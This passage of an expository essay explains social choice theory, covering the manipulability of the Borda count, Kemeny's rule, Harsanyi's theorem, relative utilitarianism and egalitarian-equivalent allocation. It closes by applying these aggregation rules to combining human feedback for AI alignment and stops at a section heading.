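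- If a wins, b should win once a leaves, but a majority prefers c to b.
- If b wins, c should win once b leaves, but a majority prefers a to c.
- If c wins, b should win once c leaves, but a majority prefers a to b.

Each of these majorities is 11 to 10. Adding voters to the two large groups can make the share who separate a and b as small as one likes, and the contradiction remains.

### Why some voter can always gain by misreporting

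Now suppose that z is not a clone, and that the two people who rank y, x, z consider reporting y, z, x. If only one of them does so, x and y tie at 7 points, which that person prefers to a win for x. If both do, y wins. Supporters of x can retaliate. If two of the three report x, z, y, then x again leads y, by 6 points to 5, and z has 4 even though all five people consider it the worst alternative. Borda said that his method was "intended for only honest men".

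Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem extends far beyond the Borda count. Their theorem covers every rule that selects one winner from people's rankings, whatever those rankings are. If there are at least three alternatives and each can win, the rule either makes one person a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

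The theorem follows from Arrow's through the independence condition. Suppose that under some rule no one can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. If x wins, and one person then changes their ranking without raising anything above x, x must still win. If w won instead, the person's old ranking must place x above w, because otherwise they could have gained by reporting the new one. The new ranking also places x above w, since nothing has risen above x. Someone who sincerely held the new ranking could therefore gain by reporting the old one, which contradicts the assumption.

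We can now use the rule to construct a social ranking. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order of the two, and see which one wins. Rearranging the other alternatives doesn't raise any of them above the winner, so it can't affect the result. The comparison therefore depends only on how each person orders x and y, as Arrow's independence condition requires.

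The same reasoning shows that the constructed ranking satisfies the Pareto condition and has no cycles. If we move three alternatives to the top of everyone's ranking, the winner beats each of the other two in pairwise comparisons, because lowering the third alternative doesn't raise anything above the winner. By Arrow's theorem, the constructed ranking has a dictator, and that person's favourite must always win under the original rule.

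The first step of this argument fails for the Borda count. In the second set of ballots, y wins. If the two people who report y, z, x then move x above z, they raise nothing above y, yet y loses. They still rank y above x, and only the gap between the two has changed.

If people can hold only the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, the Borda count satisfies Arrow's independence, and no one can gain by misreporting their ranking. Maskin cites a 2006 result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, for three alternatives, this is essentially the only set of rankings for which no one can gain by misreporting under the Borda count.

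### How often misreporting pays

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that opportunities to manipulate exist, but did not show how common they are. According to the survey in *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022), the probability that one voter can manipulate the Borda count approaches zero as the electorate grows.

Groups of voters can manipulate an election more easily than a single voter can. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* compares rules that award points for ranks, assuming that every ranking is equally likely. With three candidates and n voters, the Borda count is less vulnerable than plurality rule to groups smaller than 0.25√n, but a group of at least 2√n can very probably manipulate either rule. With 10,000 voters, those sizes are 25 and 200 people. Assuming equally likely rankings makes elections very close, so small groups have more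 influence than they would in most real electorates.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) allows for some agreement among voters. Each voter holds the same fixed ranking with probability θ, and otherwise a random one. A profile is manipulable if some group of voters could misreport their rankings, while everyone else votes honestly, and get a winner they all prefer to the one honest voting would produce. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible when θ is below a threshold and almost never when θ is above it. With m candidates, the threshold is (m − 2)/(m + 1) for the Borda count and (m − 2)/(3m − 2) for plurality rule.

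| Number of candidates | Borda count | Plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 73% | 29% |

Let x and y be first and second in the shared ranking. The Borda threshold is the value of θ at which x's lead over y under honest voting equals the most y can gain on x through misreporting. The random rankings cancel out on average, so x's honest lead is θ points per voter. Half of the voters with random rankings prefer y to x. They rank y (m + 1)/3 places above x on average, and can increase this to m − 1 by putting y first and x last. Averaged over the whole electorate, y then gains (1 − θ)(m − 2)/3 points per voter on x, which exceeds x's lead exactly when θ is below (m − 2)/(m + 1). These voters must also spread the middle places among the other candidates so that none of them overtakes y.

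Each additional candidate makes the Borda count easier to manipulate, because it gives voters another rank they can use to exaggerate the gap between two others. Durand also tested the model on rankings from Netflix users and on FairVote's election data. The model predicted which rules were more vulnerable, although the rates of manipulability differed greatly between the two datasets.

These calculations test whether a successful manipulation exists, and assume that the group can find it. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied how much a single voter needs to know to manipulate successfully. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's utilities and partial information about the other votes.

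Networks could learn to manipulate the Borda count profitably when they knew only which candidate a majority preferred in each pair, and knowing the size of the majorities helped further. Instant-runoff voting was much harder for networks with limited information to manipulate, although a voter with full information could do so quite profitably. Split Cycle and Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst majority loss is smallest, were the most resistant overall. When the researchers placed voters and candidates at random points on a plane and had voters prefer nearer candidates, even the best networks could not learn to manipulate either rule profitably.

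Computational difficulty offers little extra protection against manipulation. *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* (2017) notes that finding a successful group manipulation of the Borda count is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But the simple algorithms in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) found optimal manipulations in many elections. Voters can also act strategically without algorithms. The same paper cites evidence of strategic voting in Kiribati in 1991, when a variant of the Borda count selected the candidates for president.

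### Fixing the alternatives in advance

If a group fixes the set of alternatives before anyone's preferences are known, as in Arrow's framework, y's supporters can't add z after seeing that x is ahead. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a recurring election has different candidates each time, so somebody has to draw up a new list for every vote.

A fixed list can still contain clones. Suppose a town ranks a library, a swimming pool and a car park. If the list has one entry for the pool, a person who likes the library best and the car park least ranks those two places apart. If the list has five entries for pools of slightly different lengths, the same person ranks the library and the car park six places apart, although their opinion of both has not changed. Whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide the options, and the Borda count cannot correct for that choice.

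Listing every conceivable alternative would leave less room for choosing which ones to include, but according to Durand's formula it would make misreporting more effective. Fixing the list therefore works best when the list is short and comes from an uncontroversial source, such as a legal procedure for nominating candidates.

### Local independence and the Kemeny rule

H. Peyton Young proposed *local independence*, which protects only some comparisons from the influence of other alternatives. It requires any group of alternatives in consecutive places in the social ranking to keep the same order when all other alternatives are removed. The Borda count fails this condition in the five-person example. On the second set of ballots, it ranks y first, x second and z third, but without z it ranks x above y.

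The rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959 satisfies local independence. It selects the social ranking with the fewest disagreements with people's own rankings, where a disagreement is one person ordering one pair of alternatives the opposite way. In the Split Cycle example, four of the nine voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and three rank c, a, b, so the majorities form a cycle.

| Social ranking | Over a and b | Over b and c | Over a and c | Total disagreements |
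|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| b, c, a | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| b, a, c | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| c, b, a | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |

The Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, although a majority of 5 to 4 prefers c to a. If b withdraws, c moves above a. Local independence allows this because b is ranked between them. It does guarantee that a stays above b if c withdraws, and that b stays above c if a withdraws.

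The Kemeny ranking has the fewest possible total disagreements, so reordering consecutive alternatives within it cannot reduce the disagreements among them. Any such reduction would also lower the total, since all other comparisons would stay the same.

Young proved in 1988 that the Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies local independence and Pareto, treats people and alternatives equally, and preserves a social ranking when two groups that share it merge. Maskin's theorem has similar conditions on equal treatment and merging but uses modified independence instead of local independence, and only the Borda count satisfies its conditions. Someone choosing between the two rules therefore has to decide which relaxation of Arrow's condition matters more.

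In the five-person example, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and x to z on both sets of ballots, so the Kemeny rule ranks x, y, z both times. Neither the clone nor the false reports help y. But if the two people sincerely rank y, z, x, their stronger opposition to x doesn't count either. The Kemeny rule uses only the number of people on each side of each comparison, so it ignores the evidence of how strongly people hold their preferences, which was Maskin's reason for relaxing independence.

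The Kemeny rule is also not independent of clones when majorities form a cycle. Suppose three copies of a enter the election with nine voters, and everyone ranks them directly below a. A social ranking with the four versions of a first, then b, then c, now has 8 + 3 + 20 = 31 disagreements. Putting c first, then the versions of a, then b, has 16 + 8 + 6 = 30, so c wins. The copies make the majority for c over a count four times, while the majority for b over c still counts once.

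Voters can manipulate the rule too, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. If the two people who rank b, c, a report c, b, a instead, c beats each rival by 5 to 4 and comes first, so they get their second choice rather than their last.

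## Letting lotteries and indifference count

A clone can widen the gap between two alternatives in someone's ranking even though that person feels no more strongly about them. Economists have two other sources of information: how a person chooses between lotteries, and which combinations of goods a person finds equally good. Both still require people only to make choices.

### Utilities from lotteries

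Ann and Bob both rank tea above coffee and coffee above water. Ann can choose either coffee for certain or a lottery that gives her tea with probability p and water otherwise. If she has no preference when p is 0.9, coffee lies nine tenths of the way from water to tea on her scale. If Bob faces the same choice and has no preference when p is 0.1, coffee lies only one tenth of the way from water to tea on his. Their choices between lotteries therefore differ even though they rank the drinks identically.

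John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such numbers can represent all of a person's choices between lotteries if the choices satisfy a few axioms. The person must have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, without sudden jumps as the probabilities change. The order of two lotteries must also stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Economists call this axiom independence too, but unlike Arrow's condition, it concerns one person's choices. The person then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

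These choices do not fix a zero or a unit. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for tea, coffee and water describe the same choices as 60, 59 and 50, or 1,000, 900 and 0, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Ann's step from water to coffee is nine times her step from coffee to tea on all of these scales, but we can't tell whether her step from coffee to tea is smaller than Bob's, because multiplying all her numbers by 100 could make hers the larger one without changing any of her choices.

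### Why lotteries alone do not avoid Arrow's theorem

A lottery between x and y doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one to the other, because everyone who prefers x to y wants x to have the higher probability, however much they care. Measuring the strength of a preference requires a third alternative.

If the social comparison of x and y may depend only on people's preferences over lotteries between those two, it can depend only on how each person orders x and y. Every combination of individual rankings remains possible, so Arrow's theorem still applies to the ranking of the alternatives.

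Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would also hold if society, like its members, had cardinal utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture for rules that satisfy an additional continuity axiom and showed that it fails without that axiom.

Richer information about each person therefore doesn't help much if independence prevents a rule from using it. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) begins its abstract with a quotation to this effect. Evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does has to come from how both people compare x and y with other alternatives, so a rule that uses such evidence must violate independence.

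### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what follows if society's own preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He added a Pareto condition. In its strong form, if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers p, so does society. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

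v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

Here vᵢ is any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for person i, v₀ is one for society, the weights wᵢ are positive, and c is a constant.

An example with two people shows why the sum appears.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A coin toss between a and b gives Ann an expected utility of 3 and Bob 1.5. So does a coin toss between c and d. Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so by Pareto society is too, and society's utilities for a and b must have the same total as its utilities for c and d. A weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities plus a constant has three adjustable numbers, which are enough to match whatever utilities society assigns to a, b and c. The sum must then match society's utility for d as well, because for Ann, Bob and society alike, the utility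 of d equals that of a plus that of b minus that of c. The strong Pareto condition excludes weights that are zero or negative.

According to Peitler and Schlag, Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) point out that the proof tacitly assumed that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Without this assumption, social utility is still a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the weights are no longer unique and need not all be positive.

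The most questionable premise is that society should treat lotteries as an individual does. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, Ann and Bob both need it, and society finds it equally good to give it to either. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to simply give it to Ann. But under the axioms, society cannot prefer the toss. If the toss were better than giving the dose to Ann, then replacing Ann with Bob in half the cases would be an improvement, so Bob would have to be the better recipient, which contradicts the assumption that either is equally good. Peitler and Schlag nevertheless think society's evaluation should be rational in this sense, and they use this argument against well-known solutions to bargaining problems.

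The theorem leaves the weights open, so accepting every premise is not enough to determine a social ranking. Even "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses a unit of utility for each person, because doubling all of Bob's utilities and halving his weight changes nothing. If those units depend on people's preferences about alternatives other than x and y, the social comparison of x and y will violate independence.

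### Relative utilitarianism

The simplest choice of unit is the distance between a person's worst and best alternatives. Relative utilitarianism sets everyone's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1, and then adds the results:

W(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

In this formula, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest utilities that person i assigns to any alternative. Someone who is indifferent among all the alternatives contributes 0 for each one.

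Clones distort the result much less here than under the Borda count, because a near-copy hardly changes the gap between x and y on a scale built from lotteries. Suppose that y's supporters in the five-person example add z, a slightly inferior copy of y. The three people who prefer x might value x, y and z at 1, 0.01 and 0, and the other two at 0, 1 and 0.99. The totals are 3 for x, 2.03 for y and 1.98 for z, so x still wins, whereas under the Borda count adding z made y the winner.

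A new best or worst alternative can change the totals a great deal. This is explicit in the conditions that lead to relative utilitarianism.

### Which alternatives a rule may ignore

Suppose Ann values x at 1 and y at 0, and Bob values x at 0 and y at 1. A third alternative can relate to these two in several ways.

| Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Relation to x and y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Redundant: both people find it as good as a 70% chance of x and a 30% chance of y |
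| 0.9 | 0.6 | Comparable: Ann matches it with a 90% chance of x, and Bob with a 60% chance of y |
| −1 | 0.5 | Neither: Ann likes it less than any lottery between x and y |

An alternative is *redundant* if there is a single lottery over the other alternatives that everyone considers exactly as good as it. It is *comparable* if each person considers some lottery over the others exactly as good, even if the lottery differs from person to person. Every redundant alternative is therefore comparable, but not every comparable alternative is redundant.

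Dhillon and Mertens replace Arrow's condition with *independence of redundant alternatives*. As Peitler and Schlag restate it, a change in people's preferences about alternatives off the menu must not affect the social ranking of the menu, as long as all those alternatives are redundant before and after the change. Dhillon and Mertens say their condition mainly removes the requirement that society ignore how strongly people prefer things. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies their axioms, which are weakened versions of Arrow's.

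Peitler and Schlag wanted to stay closer to Arrow, so they require a rule to ignore comparable alternatives too. They prove two theorems, which relax different things. Both require society's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and strong Pareto, and to treat people equally.

| | Relaxing independence | Relaxing menu independence |
|---|---|---|
| What stays in full | Removing alternatives from the menu never changes the ranking of the rest | Preferences about anything off the menu never count |
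| What must still make no difference | Preferences about comparable alternatives off the menu | Removing comparable alternatives from the menu |
| Resulting rule | Relative utilitarianism with 0 and 1 set on all conceivable alternatives | Relative utilitarianism with 0 and 1 set on the menu |

The equal weights come from a special pair of alternatives. Let p be best for Ann and worst for Bob, and let q be the reverse. If Ann and Bob exchange preferences, a rule that treats people equally must keep its ranking of p and q. But the exchange has the same effect as swapping the names of p and q, which would reverse any strict preference between them. So p and q tie. In Harsanyi's sum p scores Ann's weight and q scores Bob's, so the weights are equal. Every other alternative lies between the extremes for both people and is therefore comparable, so the rule can add or remove p and q without disturbing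 the rest. (Peitler and Schlag derive the equal treatment of p and q from their axioms.)

With n people, the theorems hold if there are at least 2n + 4 conceivable alternatives, but if there are fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

It also matters that the condition covers comparable alternatives, not only redundant ones. Peitler and Schlag describe a rule that adds 1 to each person's utility, finds the lottery that maximizes the product of these sums, and weights each person by their own sum at that lottery. With only x and y from the example, the lottery is a coin toss, both sums are 1.5, and x and y tie. If we add the alternative that Ann values at 0.9 and Bob at 0.6, it has the largest product, the sums become 1.9 and 1.6, and x ranks above y. If Ann's and Bob's values for it were swapped, y would rank above x. Independence of redundant alternatives permits these changes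 in ranking, so Dhillon and Mertens must rely on their other axioms to exclude such a rule.

### Five children

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, offers a test for any such rule. Five kindergarten children face two alternatives. Under x, each of the first four gets 1,001 toys and the fifth dies slowly and in terror from an illness. Under y, each of the first four gets 1,000 toys and the fifth is cured. The first four children prefer x and the fifth prefers y.

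To bring in more information, Peitler and Schlag add four alternatives that are conceivable but not available. In each, one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Suppose that the fifth child would also have 1,000 toys under y, and that every child values death at 0, a life with 1,000 toys at 0.999, and a life with 1,001 toys at 1.

| | Each of the first four | Fifth child | Total |
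|---|---|---|---|
| x, scaled on x and y alone | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| y, scaled on x and y alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x, scaled on all six alternatives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| y, scaled on all six alternatives | 0.999 | 0.999 | 4.995 |

When x and y are the only alternatives, x wins by 4 to 1, because everyone's preference stretches from 0 to 1 and the rule is just majority rule. On the longer scale y wins, because one more toy is a tiny part of each child's range. A value of 0.999 means that a child would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for one more toy, which is surely too reckless, but the exact value hardly matters because y wins at any value above 0.8.

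The four added alternatives can affect the result because they are not comparable to x and y. A child who would die in one of them likes it less than x and less than y, so no lottery between those two matches it. (Six conceivable alternatives are too few for the theorem, which for five people needs at least eleven. The axioms do not force this verdict in so small a setting, although the rule delivers it.)

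Pearce instead blamed the restriction to rankings, pointing out that independence holds trivially with only two alternatives because there is no third to exclude. In a second version of the story, the first four children guess that x would be better and ask to go back to playing, while the fifth says that x would plunge her into a crisis from which she might never emerge. The rankings are again unchanged, but Pearce would now lean towards y. Peitler and Schlag's extra alternatives can express this kind of knowledge as preferences.

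### Who decides what is conceivable

The answer in the kindergarten example depends on which extra alternatives are on the list. Suppose we leave out the four in which one of the other children dies, and add one in which those four children have no toys and the fifth is healthy. Having no toys is now the worst outcome for each of the four, so it scores 0 for them. The new alternative scores 1 in total, all from the fifth child, and x scores 4. The rule therefore ranks letting the fifth child die above taking away the other children's toys.

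So the scale works well only if its worst outcomes are about equally bad for everyone and its best outcomes are about equally good. People's choices can't confirm that. Pearce raises the possibility that the fifth child is so depressed that she scarcely prefers life to death. Her scale would still run from 0 to 1, so her faint preference would count as much as another child's desperate one.

The same question arises in policy. In Peitler and Schlag's example, a monopolist with no production costs sells to students and adults. It can charge students $20 and adults $35, or the law can make it charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they actually pay.

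| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students, scaled | Adults, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Adding up dollars favours one price, by $82,500 to $71,250. Peitler and Schlag instead use a scale from 0 (buying nothing) to 1 (getting the good at cost). On this scale, separate prices win if the groups are equally large, and one price wins only if students are less than about 29% of the buyers. If the scale covers only the two policies, the larger group's preferred policy wins.

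Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling on the menu in bargaining, where the parties would never agree to many of the conceivable outcomes. For public policy they recommend scaling on everything conceivable, so that a series of decisions stays consistent. They concede that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, and they suggest allowing only these two options. That limits the planner's freedom less than it appears to, since somebody still has to decide what is conceivable. There may also be no best or worst outcome to scale by. If more money is always better, for example, nobody has a best outcome. When Peitler and Schlag extend their results to infinitely many alternatives, they leave out profiles in which someone lacks a best or a worst alternative.

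### Information that is not about intensity

Pearce argues more generally for using the information that independence excludes. He imagines a sympathetic observer who knows only people's rankings and uses them to guess what each alternative would be like for each person. She updates her beliefs consistently, treats people alike and never overrules a unanimous preference. By Arrow's theorem, her social ranking must violate independence. Pearce concludes that the excluded information is always valuable to such an observer.

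This follows, but it doesn't tell her how to use the information. One of Pearce's examples, which he got from Piotr Dworczak, is the judgment of Solomon, in which two women claim a baby and Solomon proposes to cut it in half.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | She gets the baby | Woman 2 gets it | Cut it in half |
| Woman 2 | She gets the baby | Cut it in half | Woman 1 gets it |

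In the judgment of Solomon, each woman wants the baby for herself, but woman 1 would rather see it go to woman 2 than be cut in half, while woman 2 would rather see it cut in half than go to woman 1. Solomon gives the baby to woman 1. If each woman's second and third choices were swapped, he would give it to woman 2, although each would still want the baby for herself. This violates independence, and rightly so. Relative utilitarianism also violates independence, but it gives the baby to the wrong woman. It scores each outcome by adding the women's utilities, scaled from 0 for a woman's worst outcome to 1 for her best. Giving the baby to woman 1 scores 1 + 0, while giving it to woman 2 scores 1 plus whatever woman 1 assigns to seeing the baby alive with someone else, which is more than 0. The Borda count also favors woman 2, by 3 points to 2. Under both rules, woman 1's horror at cutting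 the baby in half counts as evidence that she minds less about losing to woman 2, whereas Solomon takes it as evidence that she is the mother.

### Attitudes to risk

Suppose Ann and Bob each feel that their middle alternative is halfway between their best and their worst. Ann is cautious and would gamble on her best alternative only if she had at least a 90% chance of getting it, while Bob would accept 50%. Ann's middle alternative then has a utility of 0.9, and Bob's has a utility of 0.5.

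| | Outcome for Ann | Outcome for Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option 1 | Best (1) | Middle (0.5) | 1.5 |
| First choice, option 2 | Middle (0.9) | Best (1) | 1.9 |
| Second choice, option 1 | Middle (0.9) | Worst (0) | 0.9 |
| Second choice, option 2 | Worst (0) | Middle (0.5) | 0.5 |

In each choice, the outcome matters equally to both people. Yet Ann loses the first and wins the second only because she dislikes gambling. Maskin raises this objection to using lotteries in an election.

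Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection to Harsanyi. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain only how a person ranks lotteries, and many functions besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represent the same ranking. If someone's well-being is the square of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, Harsanyi's theorem is still true, but the sum it describes is not a sum of well-being.

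Karni and Weymark answer by separating three questions: whether strength of preference means anything, whether differences on the 0 to 1 scale can measure it, and whether we can compare it between people. They say yes to all three, but as a moral judgment rather than a discovery. They compare their position with that of Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle rather than scientific proof. They don't claim theirs is the only way to measure strength of preference.

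Suppose Ann prefers p to q, Bob prefers q to p just as strongly on the 0 to 1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark require society to be indifferent too. In Harsanyi's sum, Ann's weight times the difference must then equal Bob's weight times the same difference, so their weights are equal. The argument works within a single profile, so it needs no condition linking different profiles. It is cleaner than arguments that start from Arrow's axioms, and it shows how much depends on accepting the scale.

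An aggregation rule can use lotteries without relaxing independence. In work published in 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt kept independence for preferences over lotteries but gave up transitivity, so society's preferences over lotteries may cycle.

### Comparing people through goods

When the alternatives are ways of dividing goods, economists can avoid lotteries. An *indifference curve* joins all the baskets of goods that a person finds equally good. Marc Fleurbaey proposes letting the social comparison of two allocations depend on how each person orders them and on what each person finds exactly as good as either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he traces the condition to Bengt Hansson in 1973 and Elisha Pazner in 1979. Fleurbaey calls it weak independence, though it is not Campbell's condition of that name. He also studied variants of Arrow's condition with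 Kotaro Suzumura and Koichi Tadenuma in two 2005 papers.

The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with fruit. In allocation S, Ann has 10 apples and 2 oranges, and Bob has 3 apples and 11 oranges. In T, Bob has given Ann one apple and one orange, so she has 11 apples and 3 oranges, and he has 2 apples and 10 oranges. Both want more fruit for themselves, so Ann always prefers T and Bob always prefers S. An allocation is *envy-free* if neither person would rather have the other's basket.

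In the first case, an apple is worth 9 points and an orange 7 to both people. The points show only how a person trades apples against oranges, not how happy the fruit makes them. Both baskets in S are worth 104 points to each person, so S is envy-free. In T, Ann's basket is worth 120 points and Bob's 88, so Bob envies her. In the second case, an apple is worth 7 points and an orange 9 to both people. T is then envy-free, and in S Ann envies Bob. Someone who cares about envy will rank S above T in the first case and T above S in the second. Arrow's condition rules this out because neither person has changed their order of S and T.

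An allocation is either envy-free or not, so envy-freeness doesn't rank every pair of allocations. An *egalitarian-equivalent* rule ranks them all by using a line of reference baskets, such as those with equal numbers of apples and oranges. The rule matches each person's basket to the reference basket they consider exactly as good, then ranks allocations by the smaller of the two reference baskets. In the first case, a basket with k apples and k oranges is worth 16k points, so Ann's 120 points in T are equivalent to 7.5 of each fruit.

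| | Ann's equivalent | Bob's equivalent | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 9, orange 7: allocation S | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Apple 9, orange 7: allocation T | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Apple 7, orange 9: allocation S | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Apple 7, orange 9: allocation T | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The rule ranks S first in one case and T first in the other, as concern about envy suggested. It compares Ann with Bob by amounts of fruit. Squaring everybody's points would leave the table unchanged, because each person would still find the same baskets equally good.

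The rule also satisfies Arrow's other conditions when people care only about their own baskets and always want more. It orders allocations by a number, so it cannot cycle. If everyone prefers one allocation to another, everyone's equivalent is higher there, so the smallest equivalent is higher too. Neither Ann nor Bob is a dictator, since Ann loses in the first case and Bob loses in the second. The restriction on preferences does not explain how the rule avoids the impossibility, since versions of Arrow's theorem also hold in economic settings, as Pearce notes.

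The drawback is that somebody must choose the reference baskets. Suppose Ann values an apple at 2 points and an orange at 1, while Bob values an apple at 1 and an orange at 2. In allocation P, Ann has 5 apples and 2 oranges, and Bob has 1 apple and 4 oranges. Allocation Q is the same except that one of Ann's apples goes to Bob.

| | P: Ann, Bob | Q: Ann, Bob | Higher-ranked allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
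| Reference baskets with equally many apples and oranges | 4, 3 | 3.33, 3.33 | Q |
| Reference baskets with apples only | 6, 9 | 5, 10 | P |

Bob doesn't much like apples, so he would need a lot of them to be as well off as he is with his basket, and he looks rich when measured in apples. A reference with equal numbers of each fruit seems fairer, because there are six apples and six oranges to share. But a rule that takes its reference from the available stock may rank P and Q differently when the stock changes, even if both allocations remain possible.

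Measuring well-being in goods also leaves out what the goods do for people. If Ann and Bob have the same preferences over baskets of apples and oranges, the rule treats them as equally well off with equal baskets, even if Bob is ill and gets little from his. Economists can add health to the list of goods, but they still need a list. It is hard to see what the reference baskets would be in an election, where all voters get the same winner instead of baskets of their own.

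## From a social ranking to an AI's objective

An election ends once it has a winner, but an AI system that acts on people's preferences has to keep choosing, often between options that nobody has voted on and without knowing how each will turn out. A social ranking may not contain enough information to guide those choices.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose a rule for combining people's judgments deliberately. Their example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose 23 people rank three responses from a chatbot:

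| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C and elects A by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so Ranked Pairs drops the narrowest, A over B, and elects B. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any rule based on rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators and vetoes, but this still leaves many rules to choose from.

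### What an objective needs

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a number called the reward, so every outcome the system might bring about needs a reward. Given any complete ranking of a finite list of outcomes, we can assign rewards in the same order. We cannot always do this with Split Cycle, because its defeats do not always form a ranking. In the example, B defeats C and C defeats A, but B does not defeat A. No rewards can match this, because if B's reward is higher than C's and C's is higher than A's, then B's must be higher than A's.

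The sizes of the numbers matter when the system is unsure what its actions will lead to, because it then compares averages weighted by probability. Suppose everyone values tea, coffee and water at 1, 0.9 and 0 on the scale derived from lotteries. The Borda count gives the drinks 2, 1 and 0 points per person. A system that maximises expected Borda points would choose a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water, which averages 1.2 points per person, over a guaranteed coffee, which gets 1 point. But everyone prefers the coffee, which they value at 0.9, to the gamble, which they value at 0.6. Relative utilitarianism would choose the coffee because its numbers come from people's own choices between lotteries.

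The egalitarian-equivalent rule for dividing goods has a similar problem. Suppose a system can give Ann and Bob one apple and one orange each, or toss a coin and give the winner ten of each fruit. The rule scores an allocation by the smaller of the two people's equivalent baskets. The loser of the toss gets nothing, so the toss scores 0 and the certain division scores 1. Both people may well prefer the toss.

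An objective also has to cover outcomes that nobody has ranked. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers collect judgments on a sparse sample and must extend them to new responses, new prompts and new people. Adding an outcome can also change how a rule ranks the existing outcomes against each other.

| Rule | Gives each outcome a number? | Can the system average the numbers under uncertainty? | Effect of a new outcome |
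|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Yes, its score | Not safely: the result can go against everyone's preference | Changes the gap between any two outcomes it falls between |
| Relative utilitarianism | Yes, the total of scaled utilities | Yes | Changes the scale if it is somebody's new best or worst |
| Split Cycle | Not always | No | Can complete a cycle and cancel a defeat |
| Egalitarian-equivalent rule | Yes, the smallest equivalent basket | Not safely, for the same reason as the Borda count | None if it divides the listed goods; otherwise the rule does not apply |

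Relative utilitarianism does best on this table, but it requires the most information. Someone has to know or predict how every person would choose between lotteries over all the outcomes.

Conitzer and colleagues propose to obtain such predictions by training a model of individual preferences. Given a description of a person and a response, the model estimates how that person would rate the response. Developers could then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample into a reward. Alternatively, the system could generate several responses to each request, simulate a vote on them and return the winner. This second design doesn't need a reward, so it could use Split Cycle, provided that something breaks the tie when several responses remain undefeated. Both designs depend on how well the model predicts the ratings of people who aren't in its training data.

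### Mishra's argument from Arrow and Sen

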